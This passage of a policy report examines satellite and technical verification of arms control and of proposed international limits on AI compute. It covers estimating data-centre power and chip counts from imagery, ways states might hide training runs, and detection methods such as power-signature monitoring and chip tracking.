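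The other measures carry less risk. An open silo door exposes one missile for a short time, and the silo's location is already known. Missile trucks depend on hiding when on patrol, not at base. However, Morić and Korda also mention exposing them continuously at base, which would create the same problem as with bombers. Bombers could stay in hangars and come out for a few hours on request, as under START I, but this would allow fewer checks.

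Morić and Korda would limit the danger by keeping the inspection windows short and sending the time and place through secure channels. They also want governments to use commercial images to show violations to the public without revealing what their own satellites can do. These aims conflict because anyone else can buy the images too, and the war with Iran showed how quickly they can become a targeting concern. A promise not to attack during a display would bind only the countries that made it, and Ukraine was not a party to New START.

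### Cooperation from governments that have stopped cooperating

Replacing inspections with satellites would address Putin's stated complaint in 2023, which was about foreigners visiting Russian nuclear sites. But Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, which never required visits, and the plan needs both from the start. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia's deputy foreign minister said two days before the treaty expired that talks on nuclear stability would require "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia as a whole. An informal agreement might be no easier. Asked about informally extending New START's limits, Putin's spokesman said he could hardly imagine such an agreement in this field, according to the Los Angeles Times.

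In 2026, however, the United States turned down Russia's offer to keep the treaty's limits. Its main reason was China, not the lack of inspections, so better satellite monitoring would not have changed the decision. The two countries still notify each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement, so some cooperation has survived the war in Ukraine.

Morić and Korda argue that a refusal to cooperate is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find. Russia's record supports this only weakly, because Russia refused inspections from 2022, yet American intelligence found at most a small excess over the limits. A government may refuse because it is hiding something or because it is angry about something else, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone.

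China would find the plan harder to accept than Russia or the United States. The Pentagon thinks about 100 of the 320 silos in China's three new fields hold missiles. If China opened ten at random, about three would probably hold missiles, and an adversary would learn that most of the silos were empty. China would then lose whatever protection it gets from making an attacker target all 320.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) describes a limit that might avoid this difficulty. China, Russia and the United States could each promise to stay below New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably remain under 700 even if it filled every silo, so satellites could check its compliance by counting closed silos as full. The council warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification. The promise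 would also leave China free to fill all its silos, and Washington wanted China in an agreement because its arsenal was growing.

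## AI data centres seen from orbit

No treaty limits how much computing capacity, or "compute", a country may use for artificial intelligence. If governments agreed on a limit, they would have to check it at data centres, which house the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Researchers outside government already estimate the capacity of these buildings from commercial satellite images, much as others counted China's missile silos.

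The largest sites are easy to see. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will cover more land than 450 football pitches and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. In November 2026 the biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* was one that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computers can draw about 1,037 MW, while San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

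### Fans, generators and substations

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and they produce so much of it that the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, on the roof or along the walls. The two main types are cooling towers, which are large blocks, each with a few fans several metres across, and air-cooled chillers, which are smaller boxes with many small fans.

Analysts can also recognise a data centre by its backup generators and its substation. The diesel generators stand in rows beside the main building, look like shipping containers and have no fans on top. The substation, usually an open grey yard with transformers and steel frames, connects the site to the electricity grid. Some owners also install gas turbines, which have round exhaust stacks. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

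Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 cm, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 guide from the Federation of American Scientists. Seeing the small fans on chillers requires images sharper than 30 cm. Sites also look different from country to country. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be inside a building.

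### From a tip to a count of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually learn of a data centre from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then look for it in images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county on Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for a Meta site.

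Next they look for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI centres increasingly have far fewer. Permits may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, which satellite images can't show before construction begins. Some local governments don't publish permits, and rules vary even more outside the United States.

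The analysts then buy a sharp image, identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units, and measure the fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, uses these measurements to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model put their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

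Two formulas turn cooling into electrical power:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computers and their network use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

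The last step estimates the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the processors, memory and network equipment that support each AI chip. The owner seldom discloses which chips it has installed, so Epoch infers the type from estimates of what each company had bought by then, allowing about three months between sale and use. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. (The H100 went on sale in 2022, and newer chips are faster.)

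### A 100 MW example

Suppose analysts estimate from the cooling equipment that a site uses 100 MW in total. Dividing by 1.25 for cooling and other losses leaves 80 MW for the computers. An H100 uses 0.7 kW by itself, and about 1.4 kW with its share of the server and network. The site could therefore power about 57,000 of them (80,000 ÷ 1.4).

The weakest part of this calculation is the cooling capacity. The heat a tower removes depends on how its owner runs it, including how fast the fans turn, which a still picture does not show. Epoch warns that the true capacity could be up to twice or as little as half what its model predicts, which gives a range of about 29,000 to 114,000 chips for the 100 MW site. If a treaty allowed 60,000 chips at one site, this estimate could not show whether the owner had complied, though it would still distinguish a 10 MW site from a 1,000 MW one.

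Errors have been smaller in practice. Epoch calculates that 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would narrow the range to between 41,000 and 80,000. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. However, Epoch had adjusted the model to fit these comparison figures, so the agreement is not an independent test.

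Misidentifying equipment can cause large errors in power estimates. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW for a building far too small to use that much. Comparing independent sources helps catch such mistakes. For each building at Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of total power, based on substations, turbines, cooling equipment, chips and company reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

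Satellite images do not show which chips are in a data centre's racks, and even an exact figure for its power would not identify them. Dividing Epoch's figures for power by those for computing capacity gives about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2, a site the AI company xAI built near Memphis, Tennessee, but about 2.1 kW at a Huawei site in China, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. The same 80 MW would therefore support about 96,000 H100-equivalents with the chips at Colossus 2, but about 38,000 with those at the Huawei site.

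### The 15 per cent figure

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) says that the 13 American sites Epoch had mapped held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, or about 17 per cent by these rounded numbers. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, gave the figure as roughly 15 per cent as of November 2025, but mistakenly described it as the share held by data centres too obscure for Epoch to find.

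Epoch had started with the largest American sites and had not yet studied most of the others, so the remaining 85 per cent was not necessarily hidden. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, and by 3 December the share was 46 per cent. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the latest figure runs from 30 to 79 per cent, so the true share could be a third or three-quarters.

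### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Huawei itself announced the project, so Epoch's analysts knew where to look. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the south and west zones, cooling towers and chillers crowd the roofs. One building in the north zone has only three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone probably does not hold powerful AI chips.

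Epoch estimated that the cooling equipment on four finished buildings could support 286 MW of computers. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch compared this with the site's substation, which can supply 304 MW, and its backup generators, which can supply 230 MW. The three figures are close enough to make a large error unlikely.

Epoch multiplied its figures by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, because cooling capacity does not show how many racks are full. This reduces 286 MW to about 217 MW. The 76 per cent came from a report, and a government that wanted to understate its compute could publish a lower figure.

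Satellite images also gave clues about when each building began working. A satellite camera records red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured ghosts in the picture. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside were further signs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the following timeline:

| Building | Start of operation | Main evidence | Running total of IT power | Running total of H100-equivalents |
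|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, west zone | June 2025 | Moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4, south zone | May 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5, south zone | August 2026 | Moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2, west zone | December 2026 (forecast) | Official notice of completion | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 6, south zone | February 2028 (forecast) | Building work and earlier building times | 351 MW | 141,000 |

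The dates are those of the images, and a building may have started earlier, since Epoch had only seven sharp images of the site.

From Huawei's sales, and assuming that chips were installed four months after sale, Cottier and Bye estimated that the working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. By Huawei's own figures, a 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100. The total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That made Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, though it had only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

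The uncertainty hardly affects that comparison, because even the top of the range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. It would matter much more if a treaty required China to keep every site below 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the Horinger images would not show whether China had complied.

### Announcements checked against pictures

The Federation of American Scientists compared company statements with satellite images. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site at Ajman and said that crews had broken ground, which an image from the day before confirmed. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that crews had not yet finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something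 narrower by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by September 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

The discrepancy was clearer at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken in April 2025 from an aircraft arranged by local campaigners showed 35. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. This resembles checking a limit on missile launchers, since the permit set a number and the turbines stood outdoors where they could be counted from above, but chips can't be counted this way.

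The federation found satellites more useful for following construction than for watching a finished site, where the only visible change may be the cars in the car park. Before the roof goes on, images of the foundations may even show where the rows of racks will go. Construction is also slow, which helps observers. At the sites in Epoch's first survey, companies took or expected to take between one and 3.6 years to reach 1,000 MW from the start of work. At Horinger, about 20 months passed between land clearing and the first working building. But a company could put AI chips into an ordinary data centre much faster, and the first outward sign might be extra cooling towers on the roof.

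### Searching without a tip

Finding an undeclared data centre would be harder than measuring a declared one. The 100,000 square metre Ajman site would fill about 1,000 pixels in one of Sentinel-2's free 10 m images, some 25 times as many as one of the domes over China's silos. But the domes were easier to recognise because they had an unusual shape and stood in a desert. At this resolution, a data centre is one large pale roof among many, and the fans that would identify it are smaller than one pixel.

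Images sharp enough to show the fans cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars a square kilometre, according to the federation. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million. A government with its own satellites would not have to pay this, but it would still have to examine the images. The federation considers automatic detection of data centres mostly theoretical for now, because programs would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. It doubts that analysts could find even very large centres without already knowing roughly where they were.

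Telling AI centres apart from other buildings would remain difficult. Cooling towers, generators and a substation together usually rule out a warehouse or an ordinary factory, but not a data centre that handles bank records or a bitcoin mine, which also packs power-hungry chips closely together. A nearby substation may also belong to an unrelated factory. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

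Neither Epoch nor the federation reports testing how many undeclared data centres its method would find. Such a test would give analysts only images, without news or permits, of a region where someone else knew every data centre. It would count both the centres they found and the factories they mistook for data centres. Epoch's coverage of 46 per cent does not show how well its method would find undeclared sites, because its analysts learned of many of the sites it covers from people who willingly publicised them.

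### What heat sensors could add

Thermal images could show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses heat images from drones, but drones have to fly close to the site, so they would need permission from the state being checked. The federation suggests trying satellites instead, and points to HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026. Its images resolve details as small as 3.5 m. At that resolution, the Ajman building would cover about 8,000 pixels, but a cooling fan 5.5 m wide would cover only one or two in each direction.

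A thermal image of an AI data centre would show hot spots at the cooling equipment, where most of the heat leaves. If the heat from a 100 MW centre were spread evenly over a roof of 100,000 square metres, it would come to 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong midday sunshine delivers. Analysts would therefore do better at night, when the Sun is not heating the neighbouring roofs. The hot spots would show that something in the building uses a lot of power, but a steelworks or an ordinary data centre of the same size would also be warm. The image would give only a rough idea of the power used, because air carries away much of the heat without warming any surface.

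### Underground, underwater or in small pieces

A state hiding a 100 MW data centre underground would have to excavate about 500,000 cubic metres of rock if the centre had as much floor space as the Ajman data centre and 5 m ceilings. That is about as much as for 450 Minuteman silos. Closely packed AI racks would need much less space, and an old mine or tunnel would need little new digging.

The heat would be harder to hide. A 100 MW centre cooled only by evaporation would need roughly 3,500 tonnes of water a day and would have to release it as vapour. If the heat went into a river instead, it would warm a flow of 24 cubic metres a second by 1 °C. Thermal sensors already find reactors by such warm water. An underwater centre would pass its heat directly to the sea, which dilutes it much faster, so analysts would have to look for power cables coming ashore and for ships that installed or serviced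 the equipment.

Using small sites might be the simplest way to avoid detection. Ten sites of 10 MW could together hold as many chips as one of 100 MW, and each might fit into an existing building in a city. The federation limits its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW for this reason, and Epoch AI concedes that many smaller sites could add up to a significant amount of compute. But more sites also give an observer more chances to find one. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of all ten staying hidden would be only about one in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), though finding one would expose only a tenth of the chips. This leaves open whether scattered sites could work together on a single AI model.

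### Chips, electricity and customers

Analysts could use records of chip sales to learn that chips were missing before they knew where to look. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales provide a starting count, which Washington lacked in Cuba. Any chips that analysts cannot match to a known site must be somewhere else. Cottier and Bye made this kind of comparison for the Horinger campus, which would account for about 11 per cent of the estimated 907,000 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The comparison is only a check on plausibility, because they had also used the sales figures to decide which chips were there. Smuggled chips and unreported production would make the count less reliable.

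Electricity is harder to obtain unnoticed. The Memphis utility published a satellite image marked with the locations and capacities of two substations serving Colossus. The federation inferred from the size of a third substation that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched a later announcement by the utility. In a closed country, the grid operator might work for the government hiding the site. On-site turbines would avoid the grid, but they stand outdoors and need fuel.

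Some of a country's compute may also be abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies got about a fifth of their compute by renting chips in other countries, much of it in Southeast Asia. For the compute best suited to training the most advanced models, the share was a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. Pictures of every building in China would miss all of this rented compute. Pictures of the foreign data centres would not help much either, because the contracts showing who uses which chips are often secret.

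A new American rule is meant to fill this gap through export licensing. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The American government treats a data centre that does not answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without such information Washington could not know how China was using its compute. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

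Inspectors could answer many of the questions the images leave open by counting racks, reading chip labels and checking electricity meters, much as they used the transformers at Tarmiya to rule out the analysts' guesses. But they would need a reason to visit a particular building, which might come from images, sales records or a defector. Companies would also resist letting foreigners see their newest hardware and learn who their customers were.

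## Proposed limits on AI training runs: what images cannot check

Research on AI agreements has focused on training runs, the large computations that produce AI models, because the size of a run has been a rough guide to how powerful the model will be. Daley describes a deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. It would require each country to declare in advance any run that used more than a set number of operations on listed types of chip, and would forbid any such run that its operator had not declared and opened to monitoring. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access when the two did not match. The agreement would give each government warning of the other's progress without capping it.

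### The same site, 58 days later

The 100 MW site in the earlier example could power about 57,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 35 per cent of full speed, the site performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second (57,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) and needs about 5 million seconds, or 58 days, to perform 10²⁶. That is ten times the number of operations used to train the most powerful models of 2024, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

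Satellite images can help analysts estimate this capacity. If the true number of chips could be half or twice the estimate, the time needed could be anywhere from one to four months. But even an exact count would not show what the site did with the 58 days. It might have done one run of 10²⁶ operations, ten runs of 10²⁵, or none at all, if the chips spent the time answering users' questions (inference). The cooling fans would run in all three cases. If the agreed limit were 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the owner would have to declare only the single large run.

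Negotiators could choose a limit that is easier to check by satellite. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement can set its threshold in total operations or in operations per second. Peak speed depends only on the number and type of chips, so images and sales records would give a rough check on it. But a limit on speed would also apply to large sites that only serve users, which Daley's agreement is meant to allow.

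### What the proposals ask of satellites

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to check an AI agreement. Five need no permission from the state under suspicion: remote sensing, whistleblowers, and analysis of electricity use, customs records and large payments. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need its consent. The other two need an agreement on hardware that would make chips report their location or signal a forbidden use. Satellites would look for the cooling units and heat of undeclared data centres and chip factories. Wasil and colleagues consider the heat hard to mask unless the building is underground or releases it into a large body of water. They leave training at declared sites to inspectors, who would read chip logs and training records.

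*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives satellites a smaller part. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. They think searching for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but a government could probably hide 5,000. That many H100s need about 6 MW, and some 500 data centres around the world already have more than 10 MW. They also mention that a government could switch off its AI data centres in an emergency. A heat image might confirm this, since a cold building is good evidence that nobody is training a model inside.

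The most detailed scheme comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND. They divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the operator really do the work it declared?
- Does that work obey the rules?
- Did the known data centres also do work that nobody declared?
- Are there hidden data centres, or scattered chips that could work together?

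A cheating state would exploit whatever inspectors were worst at checking. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work such as spying and interception. They list satellite images separately, among 15 supplementary methods that a determined state could get round, and the images are relevant only to detecting hidden data centres.

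Images may still make cheating harder. A state that put a data centre under water to hide it from cameras might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and somebody there might reveal the project. In 1972 satellites did most of the verification, and spies supplemented them. For training runs, Baker and colleagues reverse these roles, making satellites the supplement.

### Accounting for the chips' time

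An inspector who counts the chips in a declared data centre learns the site's capacity more exactly than a satellite could show it, but not how the owner used it. The proposals therefore need some way to check the owner's records. One is to repeat part of the declared work:

1. During training, the operator saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals, along with the data and settings.
2. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
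3. A computer centre that both governments trust starts from the copy at the beginning of an interval, repeats the work, and compares its result with the next copy.
4. The centre reports only whether they match, so the model itself stays secret.

An operator might be able to invent records that pass this test, so inspectors would need further checks on the data and code. They would also need the trusted centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

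Inspectors would then add up the work they had confirmed and work out how much of the chips' time was unaccounted for. If they confirmed 90 per cent of the work at the 57,000-chip site, about 10²⁵ operations would remain unexplained after 58 days. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take 580 days at one such site, or 58 days if ten worked together.

An honest operator's declaration can also leave out some of the work its chips did. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a third of their work would be missing from the declaration.

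Another method is to make a large run impractical rather than detect it. When a model is trained across many chips, each group of chips usually works on different data, and the groups repeatedly exchange the corrections they calculate for the model. If the model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and each correction takes two bytes, every exchange involves about 2 terabytes per group. A group that writes 100,000 words a second for users sends out less than 1 megabyte a second. If inspectors capped each group's outside connection at 10 megabytes a second, it could still serve text as before, but a single exchange would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of them.

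Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of about 128 and capping the data that moves in and out of each group. They think existing network equipment, inspections and security cameras would be enough to enforce the cap, without anyone reading the company's code. The cap would obstruct permitted services that send images or video, and training methods that exchange corrections less often would weaken it.

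Their estimates of how soon each method could be ready date from November 2024:

| Method | What it would add to a satellite image | Time to readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and keep a register | An exact count, and a warning if chips leave | Under a year |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Evidence of what staff worked on | Under a year |
| Caps on connections between groups of chips | Assurance that the groups did not train one model together | Under a year |
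| Re-running part of the declared work | Confirmation that a declared run took place | 1 to 5 years |
| A secure processor beside each chip | A record of the chip's work, or a block on some uses | 2 to 5 years |
| Chips that report their own location | A check that chips have not moved to a hidden site | At least 2 years |

The methods that are ready soonest need the most access or depend most on people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might reveal a violation, but a state could give secret work to a small, closely watched team. The methods that reveal least about a company are the least mature. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of ordinary chips, and hardware flaws often can't be repaired. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost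 about $120 billion.

### Experiments in 2026

Researchers have begun to test some of the technical methods. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can pick out this rhythm when an operator hides training inside declared inference. When the disguised runs were long, the test caught most of them within a day. With the best disguise the researchers found, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. At the 57,000-chip site, that would stretch a 58-day run to about 112 days. Satellite heat images could not replace the meter, because the power use changes within seconds and a satellite sees the site only for moments at a time.

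*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a related experiment on a much smaller scale, which used sensors from the engineering company Amodo Design to measure the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The recordings cover training, inference and unrelated work, including bursts of training hidden in work declared as serving. A treaty would have to cover tens of thousands of chips, in buildings whose owners might be trying to produce misleading readings.

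*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes placing a recorder on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could check an operator's declaration against the recordings. Neither the recorder nor the power meters would help at a site that the inspectors did not know about.

Ordinary inspection remains the most usable method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. The strictest auditing would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The specialists who defined that standard say it is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". In June 2026 the US government also thought the tools were too immature for a treaty, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic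 Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

### Smaller sites and cheaper runs

Companies usually do their largest training runs at one or a few sites for convenience, but Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres, and researchers are developing methods that need less communication between sites. A state could divide the 57,000 chips among 12 sites of about 5,000 each. If splitting the run increased the computing needed by 30 per cent, it would take 75 days instead of 58. Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to cheat would accept such a penalty. Each site would need only about 6 MW, too little for analysts to estimate its capacity from satellite images.

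This is a strong reason to track chips as well as buildings, since the 12 sites still need 57,000 chips. Tracking would become much less useful if ordinary gaming hardware could do the same work. However, Baker and colleagues point out that a network of thousands of consumer machines would need many accomplices, which would help whistleblower programmes.

Improvements in efficiency cause a problem that develops more slowly. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year, and that the work chips do per unit of energy grows about 1.6-fold a year. If both trends held for two years, a run that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The 57,000 chips could finish it in just over six days, or a site with the newest chips could do it in 58 days on about 4 MW instead of 100.

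A fixed limit would therefore allow more powerful models every year, and if the limit were lowered to compensate, it would soon apply to sites too small to find from orbit. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could keep AI below a given level of ability indefinitely. An agreement could instead make sure that governments understood the newest models in time to prepare defences before others copied them. Slowing the growth in chip production would buy more time, at a high cost.

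Companies can also improve a model without another large run by training it further on a smaller set of examples or letting it use more computing on each answer. Daley notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, can gain new abilities this way. Some of the inference that an agreement permitted could then produce the abilities that the agreement was meant to reveal in advance.

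Finally, a finished model is easy to copy. The trillion-parameter model above would take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". By contrast, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was still there to demolish when the Soviet Union admitted the breach, six years after an American satellite first photographed it. An AI agreement would have to detect a suspicious run, determine what it was and stop it within weeks. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed beforehand, such as stricter inspections or suspended access to markets.

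### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that faster and more detailed monitoring, which would seem to solve most of these problems, could also make agreement less likely. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure, and adds that AI makes exposure harder to limit. Even if a data centre reports only whether it has stayed within the rules, a long series of reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring notices and shipping records, the reports may reveal when the laboratory's next model is due or how quickly the country could expand its computing in a crisis. The state must also consider what a rival with better AI could learn from the same stored data years later.

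Daley expects a government that fears this to supply less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement at home can then point to the uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which would expose still more. His example comes from the talks on banning nuclear tests. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat, and supporters stressed the difficulties.

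Daley proposes two measures to slow this cycle. First, monitoring systems should release only the answer to the agreed question, and the monitored state should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. Second, independent experts should test the supposed ways of cheating before negotiators argue about them. He does not claim that either would end the problem, and he calls it conjecture that the first could work against a hostile government.

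His description of the incentives is persuasive, but nuclear treaties have not always followed the cycle he fears. Demands for access grew between SALT I and START I, and Moscow eventually accepted inspectors at its missile bases, though only after a change of leadership. Satellites don't fit the cycle well either. A government cannot withhold images of its roofs, so satellites provide a minimum level of monitoring even when it fears exposure. But the images also make other data more revealing, which is a reason to limit how much is combined.

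### What carries over from nuclear weapons

The more hopeful argument is that a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of power and a supply chain that passes through a few companies. Daley accepts this and thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, because a large run produces evidence before the model is finished.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared the difficulties of verifying limits on AI training with those that nuclear negotiators had overcome. Governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases. By Baker's rough calculation, inspections of only the largest training runs would cost no more, and interrupt work no more, than inspections of civilian nuclear plants do.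 He also found that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty (on the spread of weapons, on the superpowers' arsenals and on tests) had no known major failure. That record would not include undiscovered failures, and he counted only a few attempts at serious cheating.

Those systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors, and governments strengthened its powers after it missed Iraq's secret programme. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could quickly expand. His optimism depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear analyst Panda (2026) also advises starting the technical work before an agreement looks likely, and warns against judging verification by the worst imaginable case.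 Scientists spent two decades testing methods for the 1996 nuclear test ban before governments adopted them, but AI is changing too fast for that timetable.

The comparison with missile treaties is weaker on what inspectors would measure. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's parameters and code do not show whether it would disobey an order or escalate a conflict. An agreement on training runs avoids this difficulty by limiting computation, which can be measured, but inspectors would still not know what the resulting model can do. Another difference is that a missile silo has one purpose, while the same chips can train a forbidden model one day and serve customers the next.

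Another difference is whether both sides trust the measuring equipment. American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory for years, but the two sides never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, a 2026 essay. Each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. Several of the AI proposals depend on a chip that both sides trust. Chinese officials would have particular reason to distrust such a chip, because some American lawmakers have suggested using chips to track and remotely disable AI hardware abroad.

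NIPP (2026) rejects the comparison. It argues that China wants AI agreements because it is behind and intends to cheat, and that AI is a general-purpose technology that nobody can count and cap like missiles. The argument about China's intentions would apply to any treaty with a distrusted rival, but American negotiators reached several with the Soviet Union by insisting on verification. The argument about counting is stronger. Governments can count chips and, with enough access, computing operations, but the relation between those numbers and military power changes much faster for AI than it did for warheads.

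### What governments have agreed to

No two governments have agreed to limit training runs. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House described the dialogue as a chance to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which includes nothing that inspectors or satellites could check.

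Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Daley expects an agreement to fail in this situation. A country that believes its lead will last has little to gain from giving its rival warning, however good the monitoring is. The superpowers reached most of their nuclear agreements after each could destroy the other, when neither expected to escape that by building weapons faster.

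In August, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommended that the US government speed up the development of verification technology, so that rivals who distrust each other could reach agreements if they later wanted them. They were not sure whether the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harms, but thought the research would be useful either way.

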